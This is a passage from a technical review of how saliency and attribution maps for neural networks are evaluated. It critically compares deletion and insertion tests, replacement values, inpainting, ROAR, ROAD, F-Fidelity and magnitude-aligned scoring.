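To find out how much the choice matters for deep networks, Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet validation images. They used a ResNet50 and repeated the deletion test with different replacements, eleven in all:

- zero, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the image's own average colour, or a random colour
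- uniform or normal noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- a version of the image with its spatial frequencies scrambled, either in strength or in position

The deletion rankings changed so much between replacements that the researchers thought someone could pick one to favour a particular method. In a comparison of 14,000 maps, insertion rankings on the same network were much steadier across the eleven replacements. A smaller test on a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 maps, gave equally unreliable deletion rankings and somewhat less stable insertion rankings than on the ResNet50.

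The paper shows these rankings as plots, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement comes from methods with nearly equal scores swapping places. RISE uses a blurred canvas for insertion, but blur is not among the eleven. The stability Picard and colleagues found may therefore not extend to insertion scores computed in the usual way.

### Why they distrust the stable insertion rankings

In the linear model, insertion depends on the replacement exactly as deletion does, so its stability on a real network needs an explanation. Picard and colleagues suspected that it came from using unusual images. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of the replacement, which is usually far from anything in the training data. They argue that the score then mainly favours whichever method makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, and that the same methods do this for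 every replacement.

An altered image's out-of-distribution score is the distance between the network's internal features for that image and its features for the nearest training image. For insertion, most of the steps that supplied 80% of the area under the curve used out-of-distribution images. For deletion, fewer steps supplied 80% of the area, and the images at those steps were still close to the training data.

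Part of this contrast follows from how the tests work. In an insertion test, a good map makes the class score rise while most of the image is still missing, so much of the area under the curve comes from heavily altered images. In a deletion test, a good map makes the score drop sharply early on, so only the first, nearly intact images contribute much to the area.

The share of the area is also a poor guide to the difference between two methods' scores. If two deletion curves both stay at 0.9 for the first few steps, those steps add to both areas but not to the difference between them. The difference comes from later steps, where more pixels have been removed. The 80% figure is a good reason to doubt insertion scores, but it doesn't show that deletion rankings depend on normal images. It also doesn't directly test the proposed explanation for insertion's stability.

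### A replacement built for one network

From these results, Picard and colleagues concluded that a replacement should do two things. It should remove the information in the pixels it covers, which they measured by how far the logits fell. It should also keep the altered image close to the training distribution, which they measured with the same nearest-neighbour distance. None of the standard replacements did well on both, and those that removed more information also produced images farther from the training distribution.

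An ideal replacement also should not push the network toward any class. Picard and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on images made up entirely of one replacement, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them, so a patch that looks empty to a person may still influence the prediction. Other researchers call this kind of skew missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes it as a systematic distortion of predictions on images with missing features, which makes feature attributions less reliable.

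Which replacement values count as empty also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 that had been trained differently. When they covered patches with the mean colour, one network's confidence in the class fell quickly, while the other's stayed high even after they had covered much of the image. The second network's training had included heavily altered images, and it had apparently learned to ignore flat patches.

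Picard and colleagues therefore built a separate replacement image for each network by feature visualisation, which searches for an image that produces a chosen response inside the network. Researchers normally look for an image that excites some part of the network strongly. Here the target was no response at all in the layer before the last:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\;\bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(a\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

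The search represents the image by its spatial frequencies. It fixes their strengths, $a$, at the dataset average and adjusts only their phases, $\varphi$, which determine where the light and dark bands fall. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the strengths and phases into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to the layer before the last. If the search reaches zero, the image contributes nothing to the logits, which then equal the last layer's biases. Images made this way for nine networks looked very different from one another.

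On the paper's plot of the two requirements, the new replacement removed information more effectively than the standard ones and stayed closer to the training distribution. This is an improvement on these measures, but the search comes close to optimising them. Features of zero give low logits almost by definition, and their distance to the nearest training image can't exceed the length of the smallest feature vector in the training set.

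Partway through a deletion test, the image is part photograph and part replacement. The search makes the replacement image empty to the network when shown whole, but a piece of it pasted beside a dog's ear may not be. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image. A lower distance from the training data also doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. Testing that would require a case where the right ranking is known.

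### Inpainting and the two meanings of a high score

Inpainting seems to offer a simpler way to keep images realistic. Blücher and colleagues compared five replacements by removing patches at random and averaging the class probability over the removals. This average is also the random control that cancels out of the symmetric relevance gain. Filling the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, kept the average highest. Patches from random training photographs, which looked natural by themselves but didn't fit the rest of the image, made it fall steeply. The average varied more with the replacement (0.188) than with the number of patches (0.074), the network (0.055) or the patch shape (0.037).

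Blücher and colleagues treat a high average as a sign that the network's outputs on altered images are reliable, whereas Picard and colleagues treat high logits after removal as a sign that the information is still present. The same result therefore counts in favor of inpainting on the first view and against it on the second.

Both readings can be right. If random gaps cover a tenth of a photograph of a dog, a good classifier should still recognise the dog, and a sharp fall in its score would suggest that the gaps themselves had disrupted the classifier. If one gap covers the dog's head and the diffusion model draws a new head, the score also stays high, but we can no longer use it to judge whether the original head mattered.

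Picard and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a husky that a network recognises by the snow behind it. A faithful map marks the snow, but when the tester removes it, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow, so the map gets a poor deletion score despite being correct. In another of their examples, a structured map and a random one led to almost the same reconstruction, and so to the same deletion score.

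One way to keep an inpainting model from redrawing the masked evidence is to tell it what to draw. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) masked the top-ranked 10% to 50% of an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill the masked area with the class the classifier had ranked second. They gave a map credit only if the prediction changed to that class.

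On all of Cohen and colleagues' convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first under pixel deletion, blur and mean colour, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first under the new test. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels disrupt the image more under the older replacements, so the prediction changes whether or not those pixels mattered. Random masks had a similar effect, often changing the prediction while most of the image was still visible.

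They also measured the gap between the average attribution method's score and a random map's, after rescaling each test's scores to the same range. On the VGG network the gap was 0.10 with mean colour, 0.18 with pixel deletion, 0.42 with blur and 0.55 with guided inpainting. A wide gap is useful, but the formula takes its absolute value, so a test that scored random maps better by the same margin would get the same result.

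The new ranking has its own biases. Averaging over patches suits coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, and it was necessary because Stable Diffusion handles isolated pixels badly. The score also weights changes using the attribution method's own map for the second class, so it depends partly on the method being evaluated. In a study with 22 participants, people strongly preferred the maps that the new test ranked first. Cohen and colleagues take this as support for both faithfulness and plausibility, but people's judgments of how well a map fits a picture are evidence only of plausibility.

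### Does the symmetric relevance gain restore agreement?

Blücher and colleagues proposed a different solution, which was to keep a simple replacement and change the score. Their starting point was a reversal among three methods, listed here from best to worst:

| Removal order | Patches from training photographs | Diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, plain gradients | Relevance propagation, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients |
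| Least important first | Relevance propagation, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, plain gradients |

Integrated Gradients drops from first to last in the ranking when the replacement value changes, and the rankings from the two removal orders differ in opposite directions. Combining the two orders in the symmetric relevance gain produced far fewer distinct rankings across the 40 set-ups.

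The remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance across the 40 set-ups was 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided gains but 0.0005 for the combined gain.

Picard and colleagues then tried the combined score with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet50, again using 14,000 maps. They found its rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They attribute the different result to the earlier study's lack of replacements that remove a lot of information. This is only partly convincing, because patches from other photographs had quickly destroyed the class score in that study. The number of methods may also matter, since the earlier study ranked six methods and a random control on 100 images, and twelve methods leave many more pairs with close scores that can swap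 places. Without a count of rankings or a correlation from the second study, we can't tell how large the disagreement is.

The linear model gives a stronger reason to expect that the combined score will sometimes fail. Its insertion and deletion scores always have the same sum when they use the same replacement, so their difference ranks maps exactly as deletion does. In the three-pixel example, gradient times input scores 2.4 and plain gradients score 0.4 with zero replacement, but with subtracted noise the scores are 1.0 and 3.0.

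The subtraction cancels the average disruption a replacement causes, which affects every method. This probably explains most of the agreement that Blücher and colleagues gained. But a replacement also changes some pixels more than others, and the subtraction can't cancel that difference. For example, a black replacement leaves a black cat almost unchanged, so marking the cat adds little to a map's score under either removal order.

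## Telling lost evidence from strange images

The out-of-distribution objection to deletion and insertion tests has three steps:

1. An image with a large part blacked out or blurred is unlike anything in the model's training data.
2. Models behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data.
3. A fall in the score may therefore come from the strangeness of the image and not from lost evidence.

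Gomez and colleagues tested the first step on a ResNet50 trained on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs. They ran the deletion and insertion tests on 100 images, recorded the network's internal representation of each altered picture, and plotted these with 500 ordinary test images using UMAP, which reduces long lists of numbers to points on a two-dimensional map. Images with 40% of their area masked already lay far from the ordinary ones. Blurred images also moved away, but less far. UMAP distorts large distances, so the plot is better evidence that the two groups separate than of how far apart they are. Some separation is also unavoidable, because a bird photograph with the bird removed is unusual no matter what replaces it.

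The clearest support for the second step comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was still in the pictures, but the first network couldn't use it.

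The third step is less secure. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a given model's output unambiguously changed because someone replaced part of its input. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs were normal means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

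They think the real problem is that chance influences the score. Suppose a language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and a word's importance is measured by swapping it for a special mask token. The training data never included that token, so the model's output for it depends largely on its random starting weights. One copy of the model might give the token a 50% chance of being positive and another copy 90%. If both give "excellent" 95%, the word's importance is 0.45 in one and 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about "excellent". People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but this one mostly reflects the random seed.

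Strange images don't spoil a comparison between saliency maps if they lower every map's curve equally. They distort the ranking only when some maps produce stranger images than others, or images whose strangeness lowers the curve more. Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels when the model wasn't retrained, but after retraining they mostly did no better than a random map.

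### Removing pixels and retraining

That retraining test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Hooker and colleagues computed a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the result, five times for each setting. Lower accuracy in the new network indicates a better map, because it means the removed pixels were ones the task needs.

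Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show the advantage of retraining. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the order looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet when each test keeps a tenth of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

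| Map | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |

Hooker and colleagues concluded from the removal test that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are far better than the simpler methods, which are no better than chance. They set the keeping test aside because its scores fall in a narrow range. But the two tests rank the seven maps in exactly opposite orders. VarGrad is the best map in the removal test but 10 points worse than random in the keeping test.

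A likely reason is the shape of the maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods spread their pixels widely. A tenth of the pixels scattered over a photograph is roughly a low-resolution copy of it, and a retrained network can classify the photograph from that copy whether the pixels ranked highest or lowest. Scattered maps would then do badly at removal and well at keeping, whatever they show about the original model. The pattern is weaker on the other two datasets, of birds and food, where VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat the random map in both tests. Even there, Integrated Gradients was the best of these seven maps at keeping and the worst at removal.

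The paper also overstates how badly the simple methods do. It describes them as worse than random on every dataset and at every level of removal, but in its own results Guided Backpropagation beats random on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels are removed. The margins are small, between 0.36 and 1.64 points.

A more basic problem is that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A faithful map marks the water. Once the water is removed from every training image, the new network learns to recognise hulls instead, its accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the redundant evidence. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and that testing several levels of removal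 should reveal redundancy as a sudden late drop. This works for the artificial data, where one set of features holds all the evidence. In the boat example, there may be no late drop until the map's ranking reaches the hull, which the original model never used.

ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset, so it can't score the map of a single photograph. And it takes a lot of computation. Testing 18 methods on three datasets, with pixels either removed or kept at five levels each, meant training about 2,700 networks.

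### What the shape of the hole gives away

A retrained network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels as well as from the pixels that remain. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white patterns showing which pixels a map had selected. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network given the full photographs.

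They describe the leak using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much one variable tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the tester has filled the holes. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the evidence in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add to the filled image, and it cancels the second term if the filling hides the holes well.

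Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a plain background, with equal odds, and a correct map marks the object. Removing the object leaves no evidence in the pixels, so the first term is 0. The position of the hole reveals the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. If the filling is solid black, the mask is visible in the picture, so the third term is 0. The total is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for a retrained network to be right every time, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. If the filling hides the hole perfectly, the third term is 1 bit and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be.

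To hide the holes, Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x \;+\; \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x$$

Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filling by its smoothness. A small network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no errors with a constant colour and many more with this noisy linear filling.

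The new filling changed the results a great deal. With constant filling and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the worst of four variants when the most important pixels went first and the best when the least important went first. With the noisy filling it was best in both. Across eight methods on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

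Retraining also made much less difference with the noisy filling. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

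Their appendix makes it possible to see how far each repair moves the ranking away from that of an ordinary test with constant filling and no retraining. These are the rank correlations with that ordinary test, where a low figure means a large change:

| Repair | Most important first, CIFAR-10 | Most important first, Food-101 | Least important first, CIFAR-10 | Least important first, Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
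| Retraining only (ROAR) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Noisy filling only (ROAD) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Both | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.15 |

Every repair substantially changes how the methods rank. When the least important pixels are removed first, the repaired rankings have almost nothing in common with the original. The original and repaired rankings can't all be right, but we can't tell from the correlations alone which one is.

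Rong and colleagues treat the agreement between removal orders as their main evidence for ROAD, but on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes, the correlation between the two orders fell from 0.32 with constant filling to −0.03 with ROAD. In the appendix, they call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can reorder them. That may be the reason, but the evidence for improved consistency still rests on CIFAR-10. Agreement is also an uncertain goal, since one removal order tests which pixels are necessary and the other tests which are sufficient. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

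They also say that leakage affects many earlier evaluations, including the one in the RISE paper, but this goes further than their evidence. The RISE paper's deletion test uses a fixed network, which has had no chance to learn which holes go with which classes. It may still react to the outline of a hole, as in the example of an oval region that looks like a balloon, but the figure of almost 80% comes from a network trained on the masks and doesn't measure that reaction.

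### Blurred maps score better

If ROAR and ROAD measure how much a map reveals about a model, changing the map without consulting the model should not improve its score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) tests this with two simple operations that use only the finished map. One blurs the map slightly, and the other replaces each value with the highest value nearby. The paper compares the processed and original maps on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. The table shows how often processing lowered the network's accuracy, which improves the score.

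| Test | Blurring | Highest nearby value |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), found the same thing on a smaller scale. Its method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, but scored about the same as Grad-CAM after the researchers smoothed its maps.

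Song and colleagues argue from the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that no operation on a map alone can add information about the model behind it. They conclude that a better score doesn't prove that a map is more informative. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the blurred maps are worse explanations. Averaging ten noisy thermometer readings adds no information either, yet the average is a better estimate of the temperature than a single reading. Neighbouring pixels usually affect a prediction in similar ways, so blurring a grainy map may make its ranking of pixels more accurate.

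Their comparison of two random controls avoids this difficulty. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses the model. On the CUB-200 bird photographs, retrained networks scored as follows:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

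The gap at 50% is 43 points, and it comes entirely from the shape of the removed area. Shape also explains most of the differences between real methods in these experiments. Song and colleagues measured the total variation of each map, which is high for grainy maps and low for smooth ones. Total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, and they recommend reporting it beside the score. A random control with the same shape as the map under test would be more informative, because it would show how much of the score comes from the shape alone.

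ROAR and ROAD therefore favour smooth, compact maps, which probably explains much of VarGrad's lead in Hooker and colleagues' results. ROAD's noisy filling can't remove this bias, because averaging the intact neighbours surrounding scattered holes restores most of what was there, while the middle of a large hole has no intact neighbours to average.

### Training the model on images with holes

Another approach is to train the model on altered images before computing any maps, so that such images resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers. They doubled each training batch by adding a copy of every example with all but 5% to 50% of its words removed at random. One adapted model can then be used to test every explanation method, which avoids ROAR's repeated training. Accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by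 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

The adapted models gave different scores and sometimes different rankings. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues measured sufficiency as the confidence a model loses when it is given only the selected words, so lower is better. With the standard model, LIME scored 20.00 and Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost always fix the prediction, did better with 11.93. With the adapted model, LIME did better, scoring 27.08 to 30.96 for Anchors. Scores were often worse on the adapted models. Hase and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that it is easier to find words whose removal pushes a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never learned to handle missing words. However, they computed new explanations for each model, so the changes reflect the explanations as well as the test.

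As in ROAR, an adapted model is a different model from the original. Hase and colleagues propose adapting the model before using it, so that people explain and test the model they rely on. This is practical because adaptation reduces accuracy only slightly. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on partly masked text and reported no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. But this doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. A good score on an adapted copy shows that the method explains the copy, and the original may rely on different evidence even if both are equally accurate.

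In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on masked and blurred photographs as well as ordinary ones, using focal loss, a training objective that discourages overconfidence. On bird photographs, accuracy on altered images rose from 44.1% to 58.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.6% to 73.9%. On the other four datasets, accuracy on ordinary images changed by about one percentage point or less.

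They then checked whether the ranking of 12 attribution methods became more consistent across photographs, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha rose by 0.07 on average after the change, but the effect varied widely. On car photographs, it rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a test that masks the salient area in one step, and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for one that masks everything else. Among four methods that alter the input, RISE had the best deletion score on about 60% of bird photographs before the change and on more than 80% after it.

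A benchmark is less noisy when its rankings agree more across photographs, but the shared ranking could still be wrong. Another risk is that Gomez and Mouchère made each training mask from a rough saliency map of the image. The mask's shape could therefore reveal the class, and the network may have learned to use that shape. That would bring back the leak that Rong and colleagues found.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning on random masks, which are unrelated to any map. They also limit the test to the amount of damage that the fine-tuning covered. If fine-tuning removed at most a share $\beta$ of the input, and the map marks a share $s$ as important, the test removes a random fraction $\alpha$ of the marked part:

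$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\; \frac{\beta}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction that the tester would like to remove. With $\beta = 0.1$, $s = 0.4$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, removing half of the marked area would take out 20% of the image. The limit lowers $\alpha$ to 0.25, which takes out 10%.

The F-Fidelity paper checked its test by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the output of one explanation method, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. Some of those earlier tests scored random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. Recovering a known ranking is much stronger evidence than agreement between two tests, but ranking noisy versions of one method's output is easier than comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients. Noise also makes a map more scattered,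 so a test that simply favoured compact maps would rank the damaged versions correctly too.

Limiting the damage doesn't fully solve the problem of strange images either. In the example, fine-tuning removed up to 10% of the pixels evenly across the image, but the test removes 25% of the pixels in the marked area and none elsewhere. The total removed is within the range used in fine-tuning, but fine-tuning didn't include removals this concentrated.

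Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) match training and test images most closely, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide the image into a grid of patches, blank out one patch at a time, and record the fall in the logit and the sum of the map's values in that patch. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists. Before testing, they fine-tune the model with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images, so it has already seen the kind of damage in the test images. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the class, so the mask can't reveal the class.

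Their accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how much of a fall is due to strangeness. Removing the most damaging patch lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.12% to 41.94% before fine-tuning, and from 76.92% to 53.97% after it. The fall shrank from 34 points to 23, so getting the network used to blank patches removed about a third of it. For a vision transformer, the fall shrank from 23.5 points to 18.2. These reductions may overstate the effect of strangeness, because fine-tuning may also have taught the networks to find evidence elsewhere in the picture. But they suggest that most of the fall from removing a single patch is due to lost evidence. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels, by contrast, retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost points.

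Hesse and colleagues ranked 23 attribution methods and found that maps often did better when they kept their positive and negative signs than when they used absolute values. Hooker and colleagues had found the opposite with ROAR. Squaring the values, which puts pixels in the same order as taking absolute values, improved all three simple methods. Both results make sense because the two tests reward different pixel orders. In Hesse and colleagues' test, a pixel that counts against the class should rank at the bottom, since removing it raises the class's logit. ROAR retrains the network, which can use the same pixel to tell the classes apart, so there it should rank near the top.

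Although the test is precise, it misses redundant evidence because it removes only one patch at a time. In the earlier example of two cats, both could count as unimportant, whereas a deletion curve would eventually remove both. The test also favours one method by design, because a map made by blanking out the same patches in the same model would get a perfect score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that using single patches is an approximation, but argue that any explanation simpler than the model must also be approximate.

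### Leaving patches out altogether

A vision transformer can run on only some of an image's patches, so a tester can remove patches without filling them in. The model turns each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. The tester deletes the tokens for the unwanted patches and runs the model on the rest. A convolutional network such as ResNet needs a full grid of pixels, so the tester has to replace the removed pixels with other values.

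*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) argued for dropping tokens. It found that blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and kept the model from using the rest of the image. Blacking out pixels also made LIME's maps inconsistent and impossible to tell apart from random ones. Dropping tokens greatly reduced this bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) makes the stronger claim that dropping tokens causes no such bias. In its examples, a ResNet-50 places partly masked photographs in plausible but wrong classes, while vision transformers with the masked tokens removed still classify them correctly.

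Those examples change two things at once, the network and the method of removing pixels. Vision transformers seem to cope better with blank patches too, judging by Hesse and colleagues' accuracy figures from before fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would run the same transformer with blank patches and with dropped tokens.

A shortened sequence may also be unfamiliar to a model trained only on complete ones. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text. With RoBERTa on film reviews, cutting words out of the sequence left accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than keeping them in place and blocking the model's attention to them. Training on text with missing words almost removed the differences between the methods they retrained with. Image researchers could likewise combine the two repairs by training a vision transformer with random patches missing and then dropping patches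 in the test. The mask's shape would still affect the score, because if neighbouring patches carry similar evidence, a transformer also loses more when the missing patches form one large gap than when the same number are scattered.

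## Scores that see only the pixel order, and maps built to win them

Whether a tester blurs pixels, fills them in or drops them, the saliency map contributes only the order in which they go. Insertion, deletion, SIC and AIC therefore can't register any change to a map that leaves this order intact. Let $a_i$ be the map's value at pixel $i$, and let $g$ be any strictly increasing function. Then

$$a_i > a_j \iff g(a_i) > g(a_j)$$

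so the maps $a$ and $g(a)$ rank the pixels identically. Each test builds its altered images from the ranking alone, so both maps lead to the same images, the same model outputs and the same score.

The proof covers adding a constant, taking logarithms of positive values and squaring them. It doesn't cover clipping the largest values, which creates ties, or changing a coarse map before enlarging it. Suppose enlarging the map gives a point halfway between two cells their average. The point between cells of 0 and 4 gets 2, and the point between two cells of 2.5 gets 2.5. Squaring the cells first gives these points 8 and 6.25, which reverses their order.

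### Four pictures with one score

Gomez and colleagues showed how much a map can change without affecting its score. They took a map of a bird photograph from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplied its values by a coefficient and applied a softmax. The softmax keeps the cells in the same order because they all share a denominator, but a larger coefficient concentrates the map on fewer cells. Their four versions look very different but have the same deletion and insertion scores.

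They proposed three additional measures that use the values. Sparsity describes how concentrated a map is. After rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, it is the highest value divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{S'_{\mathrm{mean}}}$$

A map with values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a sparsity of 2. Squaring the values raises its sparsity to 2.67. The formula doesn't involve the model, so a 7 by 7 map with one randomly chosen bright cell gets 49, while real maps for a ResNet50 got between 4.0 and 8.5. Gomez and colleagues accept this because they intend sparsity as a supplement to the other scores.

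The other two measures test calibration, meaning that a region twice as bright should have twice the effect on the class score. Let $s_k$ be the map's value for the region changed at step $k$, and $h_k$ the model's score after that step. Then

$$\mathrm{DC} = \mathrm{corr}(s_k,\; h_{k-1} - h_k), \qquad \mathrm{IC} = \mathrm{corr}(s_k,\; h_k - h_{k-1})$$

are the deletion correlation and the insertion correlation. Neither fully matches the definition of calibration, because a linear correlation stays the same when someone adds a constant to the map, whereas the ratios between its values change.

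On bird photographs, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57 for deletion and from −0.12 to 0.04 for insertion. Gomez and colleagues conclude that, for insertion, the saliency values reflect a region's effect about as well as random numbers would. They add that nobody designed the methods for calibration.

The shape of the curves may explain much of this. The ResNet50 maps had insertion scores between 0.16 and 0.27, so the class score must have stayed low until most of the picture was sharp. The largest gains came late, when the map's values were smallest, which pushes the correlation below zero. The deletion scores were below 0.04, so the class score dropped sharply in the first few steps, when the values were largest. Across the six kinds of ResNet50 map, the insertion correlation also rises almost in step with the insertion score, so it may be less informative about the maps' values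 than its name suggests.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, built the values into the score itself. Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) compares two curves. The model response, $\mathrm{MR}_k$, is the class probability after $k$ steps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 without reversing direction. The density response, $\mathrm{DR}_k$, is the share of the map's total magnitude that the first $k$ steps have used up. The gap between them is the alignment penalty:

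$$\mathrm{DR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} |A_i|}{\sum_{i \le N} |A_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{AP}_k = |\mathrm{MR}_k - \mathrm{DR}_k|$$

The insertion version subtracts the area under the penalty from the area under the model response. The deletion version uses the falling curve $1 - \mathrm{DR}_k$ and adds the penalty, because a lower deletion score is better.

Suppose an image has four regions with map values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the model's response as they are inserted is 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1. The density response is identical, so the penalty is zero and the score is 0.75. Adding 0.1 to every value keeps the order the same but changes the density response to 0, 0.50, 0.79, 0.93 and 1. The penalty rises to 0.07, and the score drops to 0.68.

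Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with two maps of a warplane photograph. The map from Left Integrated Gradients, which uses only the part of the path before the model's output levels off, is grainy, while the one from Guided Backpropagation is sharp.

| Map | Model response | Alignment penalty | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Integrated Gradients | 0.992 | 0.183 | 0.809 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.975 | 0.067 | 0.908 |

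The grainy map scores better on the ordinary insertion test, and the penalty reverses the result. Walker and colleagues consider this the expected outcome, because the grainy map puts values on pixels that don't matter.

A little algebra shows what decided it. Wherever the density curve lies below the model curve,

$$\mathrm{MR}_k - |\mathrm{MR}_k - \mathrm{DR}_k| = \mathrm{DR}_k$$

and the model's output cancels out. Model responses with areas of 0.992 and 0.975 are almost at the ceiling, so the density curves can hardly rise above them. The final scores of 0.809 and 0.908 are therefore close to the areas under the density curves, which measure how concentrated each map is. Concentrating the grainy map's values further, without changing their order, could raise its score to about 0.98 and put it ahead again.

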